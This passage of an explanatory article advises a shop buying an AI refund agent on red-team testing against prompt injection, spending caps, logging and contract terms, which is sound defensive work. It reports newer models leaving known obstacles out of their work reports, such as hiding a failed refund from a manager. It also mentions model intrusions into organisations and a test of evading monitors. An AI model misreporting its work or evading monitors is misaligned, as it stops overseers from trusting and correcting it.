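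The shop's staff are also less skilled than the people who enter Gray Swan's contests. If they break the agent, that is strong evidence against the vendor's claim, but if they can't, the test shows only that an ordinary dishonest customer will probably fail too. An outside tester costs more, but a test in which they find no failures is stronger evidence that the agent is safe. VentureBeat recommends setting the pass mark before the test, so that a buyer who already likes the product can't decide afterwards that three failures are acceptable.

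The last stage is a trial on real mail, in which the agent proposes refunds and employees approve them. VentureBeat suggests 30 days of checking before a company expands its use of an agent. The trial measures ordinary mistakes and false alarms well, but few attacks will occur in a month.

The test results should also help set the limits. Suppose the agent normally refunds about $5,000 a day. If the payment software stops at $8,000 and calls a manager, a hijacked agent can lose at most $8,000 a day through refunds, even if every attack succeeds. Legitimate refunds will sometimes trigger the stop, such as on a busy day after Christmas, but the shop can know its largest daily loss without relying on an estimate of the model's failure rate. The Cloud Security Alliance describes this goal as making prompt injection "boring".

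### What belongs in the contract

All of these results describe the agent on the day of the test, and developers replace models quickly. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. A newer model can also be worse on some measures. Besides losing some resistance to jailbreaks, the GPT-6.2 models more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work, according to an OpenAI statement that thezvi quotes. An agent with the second fault might tell a manager that it had settled a customer's case without mentioning that the refund had failed.

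The contract should therefore name the model, including any fallback model, and require notice before the vendor changes it. Thirty days would give the shop time to repeat its tests. The vendor cannot promise to keep a model, because the developer may withdraw it, so the shop also needs the right to leave without a penalty if the new version fails those tests. The vendor should give the same notice before changing the system prompt, the tools or a classifier's threshold. The shop can run the payment script after every update, since it takes minutes, and repeat the 300-email test only when the vendor changes the model or rewrites the prompt.

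The contract should also cover logs. TechRepublic advises recording tool calls, authorisation decisions and unusual sequences of privileged actions. The shop should be able to search these records itself and agree with the vendor on how long to keep them. Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions into real organisations only by searching old records it had kept.

The incident laws do not require the developer to notify the shop, so the contract has to provide for notice. The vendor could promise to report within 72 hours any action the agent took outside its permissions, any successful attack on another customer's copy of the same agent, and any warning the vendor receives from the model's developer. Reports of attacks on other customers matter most, because a malicious email that works on one shop's agent will probably work on another's.

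Vendors rarely say what would make them withdraw a claim. But VentureBeat describes a risk report in which Anthropic listed developments that would invalidate its safety conclusions for Opus 4.6, including a score above 60% on a test of evading monitors. The refund vendor could make a similar, smaller commitment. If any refund above $100 went out without an approval record, it would stop calling the limit enforced, refund the shop, and switch off automatic payments until it had found the bug.
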